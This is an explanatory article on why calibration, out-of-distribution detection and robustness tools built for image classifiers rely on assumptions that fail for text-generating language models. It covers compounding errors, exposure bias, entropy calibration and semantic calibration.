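# Which assumptions of classifier safety tools fail for text-generating models

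## What did safety tools built for classifiers assume?

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and picks one label for it from a fixed list. During the 2010s, machine-learning researchers developed several tools for deciding how far to trust such a program. Calibration is how closely the program's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs unlike the training data. Adversarial robustness research studies inputs that someone has altered to cause a mistake, and a certified defense comes with a proof that no alteration within stated limits can cause one.

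Unlike classifiers, language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, write text of no set length. They write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. People who have to show that these systems are safe still use tools built for classifiers. Some of these tools fail on language models, usually because they rely on one of three assumptions: that there is a fixed set of labels, that test points are independent draws from one distribution, or that the model makes a single decision.

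### The classifier and its confidence

In symbols, a classifier is a function f from an input x, usually a long list of numbers such as pixel values, to one of K labels. K is 10 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, 100 for its sibling CIFAR-100, and 1,000 for the larger ImageNet collection. A neural network first computes one raw score zₖ for each label, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

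pₖ(x) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The label with the largest pₖ is the prediction, and it is tempting to read that largest value as the probability that the prediction is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, checked whether one may. Write Y for the true label, Ŷ for the predicted one and P̂ for the confidence. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if

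P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1,

so that out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 are right. No finite test set can settle this for every value of p. The usual workaround is to sort the n test predictions by confidence into M bins B₁ to Bₘ, and to compare the share of right answers in each bin, acc(B), with the average confidence there, conf(B). The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

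ECE = Σ over bins B of (|B| / n) · |acc(B) − conf(B)|

Suppose a model makes 200 predictions, half with confidence 0.9 and half with confidence 0.6. If it gets 70 of the first group and 60 of the second right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, and their average, the expected calibration error (ECE), is 0.1. Because ECE is an average, it doesn't measure how reliable any single prediction is. A model that answers "heads" to every coin toss with confidence 0.5 has an ECE near zero, even though it predicts no better than chance.

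The networks of 2017 did badly on this test. A 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 had an ECE of 16.53%, nearly all of it from overconfidence. Guo and colleagues suggest this happens because, once a large network classifies almost every training example correctly, training can still reduce its loss by raising its confidence further. Their fix, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by a single number T, chosen to fit a held-out set of labelled examples. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities without changing their order, so the predictions stay the same. On that network, it cut the ECE to 1.26%. The method assumes that the training, validation and test sets all come from the same distribution. A T that suits daylight photographs may be wrong for photographs taken at night. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) recounts that by 2019 researchers were measuring how calibration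 holds up when the distribution shifts.

### Catching unfamiliar inputs

The same largest softmax value does a second job in OOD detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as a score for how familiar an input is. Written as a rule with a threshold δ, as in *Igeood* (2022), a later paper on OOD detection, it is about as simple as a detector can be:

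s(x) = maxₖ pₖ(x); flag x as out-of-distribution if s(x) ≤ δ

The score is misleading at face value, but it can still help detect unfamiliar inputs. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Real digits tended to score even higher, and a detector only has to tell the two groups apart. They measured this with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input scores above a randomly chosen unfamiliar one (50% is no better than random guessing). The AUROC was 90% for digits against noise and 95% for CIFAR-10 photographs against pictures from a collection of scenes. Detection was much worse when the unfamiliar data was similar to the familiar data. The AUROC was 61% for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newswire and then given weblogs.

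Even so, researchers still use the rule as a baseline. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the 2016 paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the score as a baseline that is still not trivial to beat. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) lists the score as a common baseline even in work on language models.

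The list of labels itself had critics before any of this. In 2013 Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, objected to what people call the closed-world assumption: that every test input belongs to one of the classes known in training. In their illustration a classifier that knows dogs, frogs and birds meets a raccoon. A typical classifier of the time drew a plane between the dogs and everything else in its training data, and so handed "dog" half of all possible inputs, including vast regions where it had seen nothing. Scheirer and colleagues call the share of the "dog" region that lies far from any training example the open space risk, and they want training to keep it small. They also give a measure of how open a problem is:

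openness = 1 − √( 2 · training classes / (testing classes + target classes) )

If a system has to identify 10 classes, trains on those 10, and is then given inputs from 100 classes in use, the openness is 1 − √(20/110), or 57%. Openness is zero when the three numbers are equal. The practical conclusion was that a recognizer must be able to reject an input as well as return the most likely class.

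One way to reject an input is to set a threshold on its softmax score. This may not work well, since it treats unfamiliar and uncertain inputs as the same thing. *Learning and the Unknown*, a 2019 survey of open-world recognition, argues that they differ because an unfamiliar input need not look uncertain to the system. The 91% confidence in random noise is an example.

### Robustness, measured and proved

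Calibration and OOD detection concern inputs that nobody has tampered with. To handle tampering one has to fix a threat model, a statement of what an adversary may change, what it knows and what counts as its success. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the form that much later work has followed. Examples (x, y) come from a data distribution, with y one of k labels. Around each x there is a set S of allowed changes δ, usually a norm ball, meaning all changes up to a certain size. In their experiments the size of a change is the largest amount by which it alters any one pixel. Training then aims at

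min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's parameters, E for the average over the data distribution, and L for the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the right label a low probability. The formula reads best from the inside out. For each example the adversary picks the allowed change that does the most damage, and the trainer looks for parameters that keep the average of those worst cases small. If the loss is close to zero for every allowed change, no attack within S can succeed.

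Their best networks kept an accuracy of over 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried, though a better attack could lower these figures. The ball was also a stand-in for whether two images look alike to a person, and they left richer notions of similarity to future work.

A certificate closes the gap that measurement leaves: it is a proof that no adversary within the stated threat model can cause the stated failure. For large networks the leading way to get one is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, put on a tight mathematical footing. Take any classifier f, add random noise to the input many times over, classify each noisy copy, and let the labels compete in a vote. The smoothed classifier g returns the winner:

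g(x) = the label c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

Suppose the winning label has probability p, with p above one half. Then g provably returns the same label for every input within distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x. Distance here is ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of pixel values, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and R is 0.64. To give a sense of scale, a distance of 1.0 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to shift a thousand pixels by 8 steps out of 255.

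This works because moving the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only a little, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and colleagues work out the worst classifier consistent with a vote share of p. After a shift of length d, its share for the winning label is still Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the area under the bell curve to the left of a point. In the example, a shift of 0.3 leaves the winner with at least 75% of the vote, and at 0.64 the guaranteed share falls to one half. If the runner-up's probability q is known separately, the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which reduces to the shorter formula when q = 1 − p. The vote shares alone can't guarantee a larger radius than this. The theorem holds for any f.

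The method still needs p, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, take a cautious lower bound, and certify the image only if that bound is above one half. They limit the chance of a false certificate to α = 0.001 per image. On ImageNet, they could certify the correct label within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images, taking 110 seconds per image.

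### Three assumptions

Safety tools built for classifiers assumed a fixed label set, meaning that every output is one of K labels known beforehand and is right exactly when it equals the true label.

Independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) here means that each test point is drawn separately from the same distribution as the data used to fit the tool. Because the distribution is the same, measurements on held-out data also apply to new data. Because the draws are separate, a mistake on one input doesn't affect the chance of a mistake on the next, and averages become more stable as the test set grows.

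The single-decision assumption is that the model receives an input and gives one output, and then the episode ends. The output does not affect any later input, and whether the model has failed depends only on that output.

| Tool | Fixed label set | Independent draws from one distribution | Single decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (ECE, temperature scaling) | Yes: "right" means equal to the true label | Yes: held-out data and test data share a distribution | Yes: one confidence per input |
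| OOD detection by maximum softmax score | Yes: the maximum runs over the K known labels | In part: familiar data fix the threshold, and the score serves to catch inputs from elsewhere | Yes: one score per input |
| Robustness inside a norm ball | Yes: failure means a wrong label | In part: examples come from one distribution, and then an adversary shifts each of them | Yes: one altered input, one prediction |
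| Randomized smoothing | Yes: the labels compete in a vote | Not for a single certificate; yes for the average over a test set | Yes: one certificate per input |

The column on independent draws is the least uniform. A smoothing certificate holds for a particular image, wherever that image came from. The proof assumes independence only for the noise, which the defender draws. The 49% figure, however, is an average over ImageNet test images, so it describes other images only if they resemble those.

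Researchers knew that these assumptions did not always hold. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work on calibration for structured outputs, and other work on inputs from a possibly adversarial source. Hendrycks and Gimpel ran into the label problem when they tried their score on speech recognition, where the output is a sequence of speech sounds. They could still detect distorted audio, but they dropped the test of whether the score separates right outputs from wrong ones, because a transcript is usually some number of edits away from the correct one rather than simply right or wrong.

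### From one label to a text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. To generate text, the model picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the next token. This process is called autoregressive generation, and the output written so far is called the prefix.

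In their textbook example the text so far is "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. If it picks "all", the new text goes back in, and "the" now gets 0.77. The probability of continuing with "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The chain rule of probability extends the multiplication to a text of any length. *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023), a paper on generating text from language models, includes the special token that marks the end:

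p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁) · p(end | w₁ … wₙ)

Each factor also depends on the prompt, the text that the user supplied. The rule is exact and does not assume independence, because every factor is conditional on everything before it.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that a language model that predicts the next word must be a probabilistic classifier over the vocabulary. Each step has a fixed label set and a softmax, so one can compute an expected calibration error or fit a temperature just as for an image classifier. This has limited use for safety, because users want to know whether the answer is true or the instructions are dangerous, and those are properties of the whole text.

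The tools still don't work if the whole text is treated as the label, because there are too many possible texts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a length of 100 tokens give 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible outputs, or about 10^470, compared with a thousand labels in ImageNet. This example isn't extreme, since Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, put a typical vocabulary in the tens of thousands and a few paragraphs of English in the hundreds of tokens.

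Treating every possible text as a separate label causes a different problem for each tool. If a model gives every token it writes a probability of 0.9, a text of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, so a threshold on that score would mostly pick out long texts. Calibration no longer has a clear definition of a right answer, because a correct reply in slightly different words counts as a different label. Semantic calibration addresses this by scoring the meaning of an answer. If a change to the input within a norm ball led to a harmless rewording of the output, it would count as a successful attack. A vote among noisy copies of the input has no winner if hardly any two copies yield the same text. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that naive smoothing over whole texts is "essentially useless", and they first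 sort the answers into a few classes.

### One decision or a hundred

Sorting texts into a few classes deals with the number of labels. It leaves the number of decisions where it was. Suppose a model takes n steps and each has a probability p of going wrong. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them go right is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each step independently has a 1% risk of error, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. So although 99% accuracy is good for a classifier, a process that needs 100 such decisions in a row to be right fails more often than it succeeds.

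The 63% comes from multiplying probabilities across steps, which depends on the steps being independent, so that after fifty good steps the risk at step 51 is still exactly 1%. Without independence, a 1% risk per step could mean anything from a 1% to a 100% chance of some error in the run. The chance is 1% if all the errors have one common cause, such as a misread instruction that spoils every step whenever it spoils any, because 99 runs in 100 are then free of error. If no run ever contains more than one error, the chance is 100%.

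The union bound avoids the issue. For steps with risks p₁ to pₙ,

P(at least one error) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

whatever the dependence between them. Adding up the risks counts a run with two errors twice, so the sum can overshoot the true figure but can never fall below it. The price is that the bound is sometimes empty. For 100 steps at 1% it gives 100%, which is true of everything. At 0.01% per step it gives 1%, while the formula for independent steps gives 0.995%, and at that level there is hardly anything to gain from assuming independence. Anyone who wants a guarantee of 1% over 100 steps, with no knowledge of how the errors hang together, has to bring the average risk per step down to 0.01%.

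Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images, each with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. By the union bound, the chance of at least one false certificate is no more than 50%. But they drew fresh noise for every image, so in this case the errors are independent. The probabilities of a correct certificate can therefore be multiplied, which lowers the limit to 39%.

Errors at different tokens of an answer are not generally independent, because no fresh noise is drawn between tokens in a way that would make them so. The model picks token 58 from a prefix containing the previous 57, so if token 20 was a mistake, it is still in the input. The union bound still holds, provided that p₅₈ is the risk at step 58 in the runs the model actually produces, including their earlier mistakes. An error rate measured on clean, human-written text can be lower than this risk.

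## What changes when a model's own output becomes its next input?

During training, a language model learns to predict the next token in text that people wrote. At each position it receives the true text so far, regardless of its earlier predictions, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. Researchers call this practice of always supplying the true text teacher forcing. When the model later writes an answer, it continues from tokens it picked itself. The mismatch between the prefixes in training and in use is called exposure bias.

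The same problem is familiar from robotics. In behavior cloning, a program learns to copy an expert, such as a driver, from recordings of what the expert saw and did. If the program drifts toward the edge of the road, the recordings may not cover its situation, because the expert never drifted there. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) show in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* that teacher forcing is behavior cloning with a particular loss function, where the prefix is the situation and the next token is the action. Both methods treat the recorded pairs of situation and action as i.i.d. data.

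The assumption that inputs are independent draws from the training distribution fails in both respects when a model generates an answer. The prefixes come from a different distribution than in training, and they depend on each other because each contains the previous one plus a token. A weaker condition can still hold for whole examples, each consisting of a prompt and its complete answer. The order of these examples may carry no information, even though the tokens within each example depend on each other.

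### What an error can cost

Suppose a model writes T tokens. Let εₜ be its chance of error at step t when the prefix is free of errors, as in training, and let ε be the average of these chances. If an error has no effect on later steps, the expected number of errors is

ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T = εT

In the worst case, the first error leads to a prefix so unfamiliar that every later token is wrong too. A first error at step t then spoils T − t + 1 tokens, which is never more than T. The chance that the first error falls on step t is at most εₜ. The expected number of errors is therefore at most

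ε₁T + ε₂T + … + ε_T T = εT²

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the two formulas give 0.1 and 10 errors. The model and its measured error rate are the same in both cases, so the hundredfold difference comes only from what happens after a mistake.

The bound of 10 is a little pessimistic. If every step carries the same risk of 0.001, the worst case is about 5, because a late error can ruin only the few remaining tokens. The worst case reaches 10 only if all the risk is on the first token, with a 10% chance of an error there that ruins all 100 tokens.

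Arora and colleagues took these bounds from Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell's work on imitation learning and tested them on the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and let it continue up to a length of 512. A second GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, stood in for the human writer. The accumulated error grew nearly quadratically with length but stayed far below the worst case. It exceeded εT, the total if errors didn't spread, by 39% when the model sampled tokens according to their probabilities and by 61% when it always took the most likely token. The εT² bound would have allowed a total hundreds of times larger than εT.

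Perplexity, the standard score for language models, measures the average loss per token on human-written text. It therefore reflects ε but contains no information about what happens after the model makes an error.

### Must long outputs fail?

In March 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun presented a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The argument rests on the formula for independent steps, by which a long answer is almost certain to contain an error. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn that formula around. If each step is right with probability p, the longest task that the model completes with probability s is

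H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps. Sinha and colleagues draw the hopeful conclusion that, once accuracy is high, an improvement that looks negligible on a short test can make the feasible task ten times longer.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that they occur at a constant rate, and that a single error ruins the task. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence against the last assumption. It examines 1,259 recordings of agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating a browser or desktop computer. In one recording, the agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field on an airline's website. It recognized the mistake at the next step, and three steps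 later it reopened the site to resume the search.

The recordings contained 1,403 errors, and the agents recovered from 725 of them without outside help. They recovered from 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks, in a median of two and three steps respectively. On desktop tasks, the recovery rate ranged from 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 65.9% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. These errors are better evidence than ones planted by an experimenter because the agents made them on their own.

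If a model recovers from only some of its errors, its chance of success still falls exponentially with the number of steps, but more slowly. If it repairs half of its errors, whenever they occur, a 1% error rate acts like a 0.5% rate, and the 69 steps become about 138. The recordings are consistent with this. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, but only 18.0% when they recovered from some and not others.

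### When training removes the dependence on length

The exponential argument takes the error rate per step as given. In practice the rate depends on training, and with the right training the error on a whole text can be independent of its length. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows this for logarithmic loss (log loss), the loss that language models normally train on.

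Let n be the number of example texts, |Π| the number of candidate models that training chooses from, and R the highest total score that a text can earn. The older analysis counts wrong actions, and bounds the shortfall against the expert by a quantity of order

RT · log|Π| / n

With one point for each good token, R equals T, and the quadratic dependence on length is back. For log loss and an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, Foster and colleagues prove a bound of order

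R · log|Π| / n

The bound no longer includes the factor T. It still grows linearly with the answer's length if each token is worth a point, but it stays constant if the whole answer gets a single verdict, because R is then 1.

This works because of the chain rule. The log losses of the separate tokens add up to −log of the probability of the entire text, so a model that minimizes their sum is also fitting the distribution of whole texts, and it has no separate step at which errors could multiply. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result in these terms. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training texts,

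D² ≤ 2 · log(|Π|/δ) / n

where D is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart the model's distribution over whole texts is from the true one. Take any score between 0 and 1 for the quality of a text. The model's average score is then at most D below that of the true distribution. If log(|Π|/δ) is 1,000 and there are a million training texts, D is at most 0.045, whether the texts have 100 tokens or 10,000.

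Real networks are much too large for such a figure to serve as a guarantee. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has a log|Π| of about 11 billion and would need about 11 trillion texts to get the same D. The theorem does establish that writing token by token isn't enough by itself to make errors grow with length.

This result requires all positions to share the same parameters, as they do in a language model, because with separate parameters for each position log|Π| would grow with T. People are random experts, in that they do not always continue a sentence in the same way. Foster and colleagues prove that for random experts scored at every token, a quadratic dependence on T is sometimes unavoidable. The dependence becomes linear again under a condition similar to recoverability, where one bad action does little harm if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

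The most demanding condition is that the true distribution is one of the candidates. Rohatgi and colleagues study the case where it isn't, which they think is likely for a model of limited capacity that has to represent all the text on the internet. In an example they construct, the best available model has a squared distance of d² from the true distribution, but training with log loss picks one whose squared distance is on the order of d²T, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of tokens. If d² is 0.0001, that squared distance is about 0.01 for 100 tokens and about 1 for 10,000 tokens, which is too large for any useful guarantee.

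Changing the per-token loss would not solve this. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that adds up separate losses per token must, in the worst case, lose a factor of order T. The training data contain enough information to avoid this factor, and a known statistical method could extract that information, but the method is impractical to compute. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to a constant, even for a simplified class of language models.

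So in theory, the exponential argument's conclusion is not inevitable, although errors can still grow with length. Whether they do in an actual model has to be measured.

### Entropy calibration

One way to measure it is to compare how uncertain a model is while writing with how well it predicts people. For a token to which the model gives probability p, the quantity −log p is zero if the model was certain of it and large if the token was improbable. Average this over text that the model writes, and the result is the model's entropy. Average it over text that people wrote, and the result is its log loss. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model p̂ entropy calibrated if the two agree:

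E[−log p̂(model's text)] = E[−log p̂(human text)]

The definition comes from a 2020 paper by Mark Braverman and colleagues. It adapts the idea that a classifier's confidence should match its accuracy, replacing confidence with entropy and the error rate with log loss. It is weaker than the classifier requirement in one respect, because it compares only overall averages instead of checking each level of confidence separately. It also does not measure truth, so a fluent falsehood can have exactly the right entropy. Too much entropy shows up as incoherent text, and too little as repetition or passages copied from the training data.

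Braverman and colleagues also showed how far the two sides can drift apart. For a model at a distance ε from the true distribution (here the KL divergence, which is an average difference in log probability), the entropy at step t can differ from the log loss by as much as

ε + √(εt)

For ε = 0.001, the bound allows a gap of 0.32 at token 100 and 1.0 at token 1,000. These are upper limits, and a particular model may drift less.

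Cao and colleagues suggest that rare tokens cause the drift. Their simplified model of a language model stores how often it saw each token in m draws from a power law, in which the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. It writes normally as long as its prefix contains only tokens that it saw at least twice. Once it has written a token that it saw only once, it derails, and all later tokens come from a distribution with higher entropy. The average entropy then rises in a nearly straight line with the length of the text, at a slope proportional to the chance of picking such a token. For large m, that chance shrinks like

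m^(1/α − 1)

When α is 1.5, the exponent is −1/3, so more data helps at a moderate pace. When α is close to 1, as it is for ordinary prose, the exponent is close to zero, so more data helps very slowly, because it brings in new rare tokens as it makes the old ones familiar.

To see whether real models behave like this, Cao and colleagues tested four families of them, with sizes from about half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. Most of the tests used base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. Each model continued 5,000 examples from each of three datasets, writing up to 1,024 tokens after 128 tokens of human text. On the human text, the log loss stayed level or fell slightly from the beginning of a passage to its end. The entropy of the models' own text kept rising. For each family, they then fitted a scaling exponent that relates the calibration error to the size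 of the model:

| Dataset | Power-law exponent α | Predicted scaling exponent | Measured, older families (Llama 2, Pythia) | Measured, newer families (Llama 3, Qwen2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| CodeContests (programs) | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

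If data and model size grow together, an exponent of −0.10 means that a tenfold reduction in calibration error takes 10¹⁰ times more data. At −0.33, it takes about a thousand times more. The prediction matches the difference between prose and code, but there are only three datasets, and the newer model families do better on prose than the older ones. Cao and colleagues guess that this comes from higher-quality and less varied data late in training. They can't check because only Pythia's training details are public.

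Chatbots write long, coherent answers even if the drift barely improves with size. One reason is truncation, which covers several ways of suppressing improbable tokens at each step. The simplest is to set the temperature, the number that temperature scaling fits for classifiers, below 1. In text generators, lower temperatures reduced the entropy but raised the log loss on human text. Cao and colleagues interpret the higher log loss as a loss of diversity, because the model gives too little probability to things that people write.

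Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, had a similar effect. It lowered the entropy and raised the log loss, leaving the largest models with too little entropy. The Llama 3 family was an exception, as its calibration error seemed to increase. Cao and colleagues suspect this is due to a fault in how the software splits text into tokens for these models.

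They also prove that the price is avoidable in principle. A single temperature applied to whole texts would calibrate the entropy without raising the log loss, but computing it means summing over every possible text. Their procedure approximates it one token at a time. It scores each candidate token v by

(1 + λ) · log p̂(v | prefix) − λ · (expected entropy of the rest of the text after v)

and applies a softmax to the scores. With a positive λ, tokens that tend to lead to chaotic continuations become less likely, while an improbable token with an orderly continuation can keep its chance. The procedure needs a separate predictor of future entropy for every step and every token in the vocabulary, so nobody could run it at a realistic size. The proof assumes, moreover, that these predictors are accurate on fresh i.i.d. samples of human-written prefixes. The repair for a failed i.i.d. assumption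 thus relies on another one, though only for the predictors.

### Models that continue from their own mistakes

Entropy measurements show that something drifts, but not whether one mistake makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn it receives one word and must add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

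To find the reason, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, due to length alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models were less affected by length, but size did not remove the effect of errors, which still reduced accuracy in models with more than 200 billion parameters.

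Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, behaved differently: the accuracy of the Qwen3 models with thinking switched on stayed the same at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards these models for correct results rather than likely continuations, and the history omits their earlier chains of thought, so each turn starts nearly afresh. In a related test of how many additions a model can carry out in a single turn, GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, which would require about 99.99% accuracy per step under the independence formula.

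This result does not extend to every kind of mistake. Unlike a wrong running total, a wrong draft solution gives the model a line of reasoning to follow. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a complete but wrong solution to a problem, told them to check it, and asked for a new one. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On hard questions from a 2025 mathematics competition, the small open model GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 59% to 21% and GPT-5 from 91% to 85%, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%. Most of the models still did worse when told that the draft was wrong. In a number puzzle whose solutions can be compared by structure, the new attempts resembled the wrong draft more than attempts made without it did.

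A mistake seems to do more damage when the task is harder. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) corrupted one step in correct chains of thought and made the model continue from there. Gemma-2-9B, a small model without special training in reasoning, carried the error into its final answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school arithmetic and in 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. A model with such training did so less often. *Pigeonholing* (2026) planted wrong answers in earlier turns of a conversation and found no strong link between the damage and the model's initial ability at the task. The role of difficulty may therefore depend on whether the error is in the reasoning or in an answer.

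A model's chance of recovering from a failed attempt also depends on how much of it the model has already written. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), a small reasoning model restarted from ten points along its own failed attempts at competition problems. It often reached the right answer from early points but rarely from later ones. *Re²* (2026) reports that, for most wrong answers, keeping even the first 20% as a prefix significantly reduced accuracy.

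Proposed fixes either train on flawed prefixes or remove them. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) starts reinforcement learning from the beginnings of failed attempts, so training includes the situations that teacher forcing leaves out. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it judged a draft wrong. On one competition, this raised its accuracy after a wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6%, compared with 51.9% when it had no draft. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts.

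Removing the mistakes worked in the addition task, where Sinha and colleagues let the model see only its most recent turns. This fix depends on the error existing only in the text. If an agent has deleted the wrong file, cleaning up its record doesn't restore the file. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that experiments on self-conditioning had used planted histories, with no environment for the errors to affect. In another study it cites, agents repeated a failed call most often when the failed step was deleted and they retried from a clean context, and their success rate did not rise.

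Mistakes in the context also affect a model's confidence. In the *Pigeonholing* experiments, earlier wrong answers reduced performance by 10 to 62% on average, depending on the model. They also lowered the entropy of the models' answers, so the models became more certain as they became less accurate. A confidence score that is reliable on a fresh question can therefore mislead when the same question follows a failed attempt.

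## What does calibration mean when answers are free text?

A language model's confidence is easy to measure when the question is multiple choice. The whole answer is one token, A, B, C or D, so the probability of that token is the confidence, and the expected calibration error (ECE) works as it does for an image classifier. Researchers call this next-token calibration, and base models usually have it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) reproduces OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam. The model's confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and much less closely afterwards.

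Labels of several tokens can also be handled, as long as someone can list them. A bank that sorts customer messages may have the labels "card_arrived" and "card_declined", which begin with the same tokens. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, arrange such labels in a tree and combine the model's token probabilities along each branch into one probability per label. They then correct the highest probability with a small network that uses the model's performance on the solved examples in its prompt. On tasks not used to train the network, this cut the average ECE of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 12.2% to 4.5%.

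Free text has no fixed list of possible answers. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The third answer begins with "The", and the probability of that token gives no information about which city will follow. Researchers often adjust the probability of a whole answer for its length, but the result still describes only one wording. A model can also have well-calibrated token probabilities and still write nonsense. Kalai and Vempala give the example of trigram models, old language models that predict each word from the two before it, which are naturally calibrated at the level of tokens but mostly produce gibberish.

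### Confidence in a meaning

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, restore the missing labels with a collapsing function, a rule or model that sorts many different texts into a few classes. Let B(x, z) be the class of answer z to question x. The model's probability for class k is the total probability of all the wordings in it:

π(k | x) = Σ p(z | x), summed over all texts z with B(x, z) = k

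The class with the largest π counts as the model's answer, and that largest value is its semantic confidence. Nobody can add up every possible text, so in practice one estimates π by asking the model the same question many times and counting the answers in each class. If seven of ten answers mean Paris, two mean Rome and one means Berlin, the estimated semantic confidence is 0.7. Counting exact texts instead would give 0.3 if the most common wording, "Paris", appeared only three times.

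A model is semantically calibrated if, among all the questions on which its semantic confidence is 0.7, the most common answer is right 70% of the time, and the same holds at every other confidence level. The ten answers are independent draws because each is generated from the question alone, even though the tokens within an answer depend on each other. But ten answers give only a rough estimate. If the true probability is 0.7, the standard error is 0.14 with ten answers and 0.06 with 50.

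### Why predicting tokens might be enough

Nothing in ordinary training mentions meanings, so it is surprising that base models turn out to be semantically calibrated at all. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it by what would happen if they weren't. Suppose that on questions where a model's semantic confidence is 0.7, its top answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could multiply the probability of every wording of that answer by 0.64 and rescale the total to one. Its confidence would drop to 0.6, and its average log loss on these questions would fall by

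0.6 · ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023

Training that minimizes log loss should not leave such an easy gain unused.

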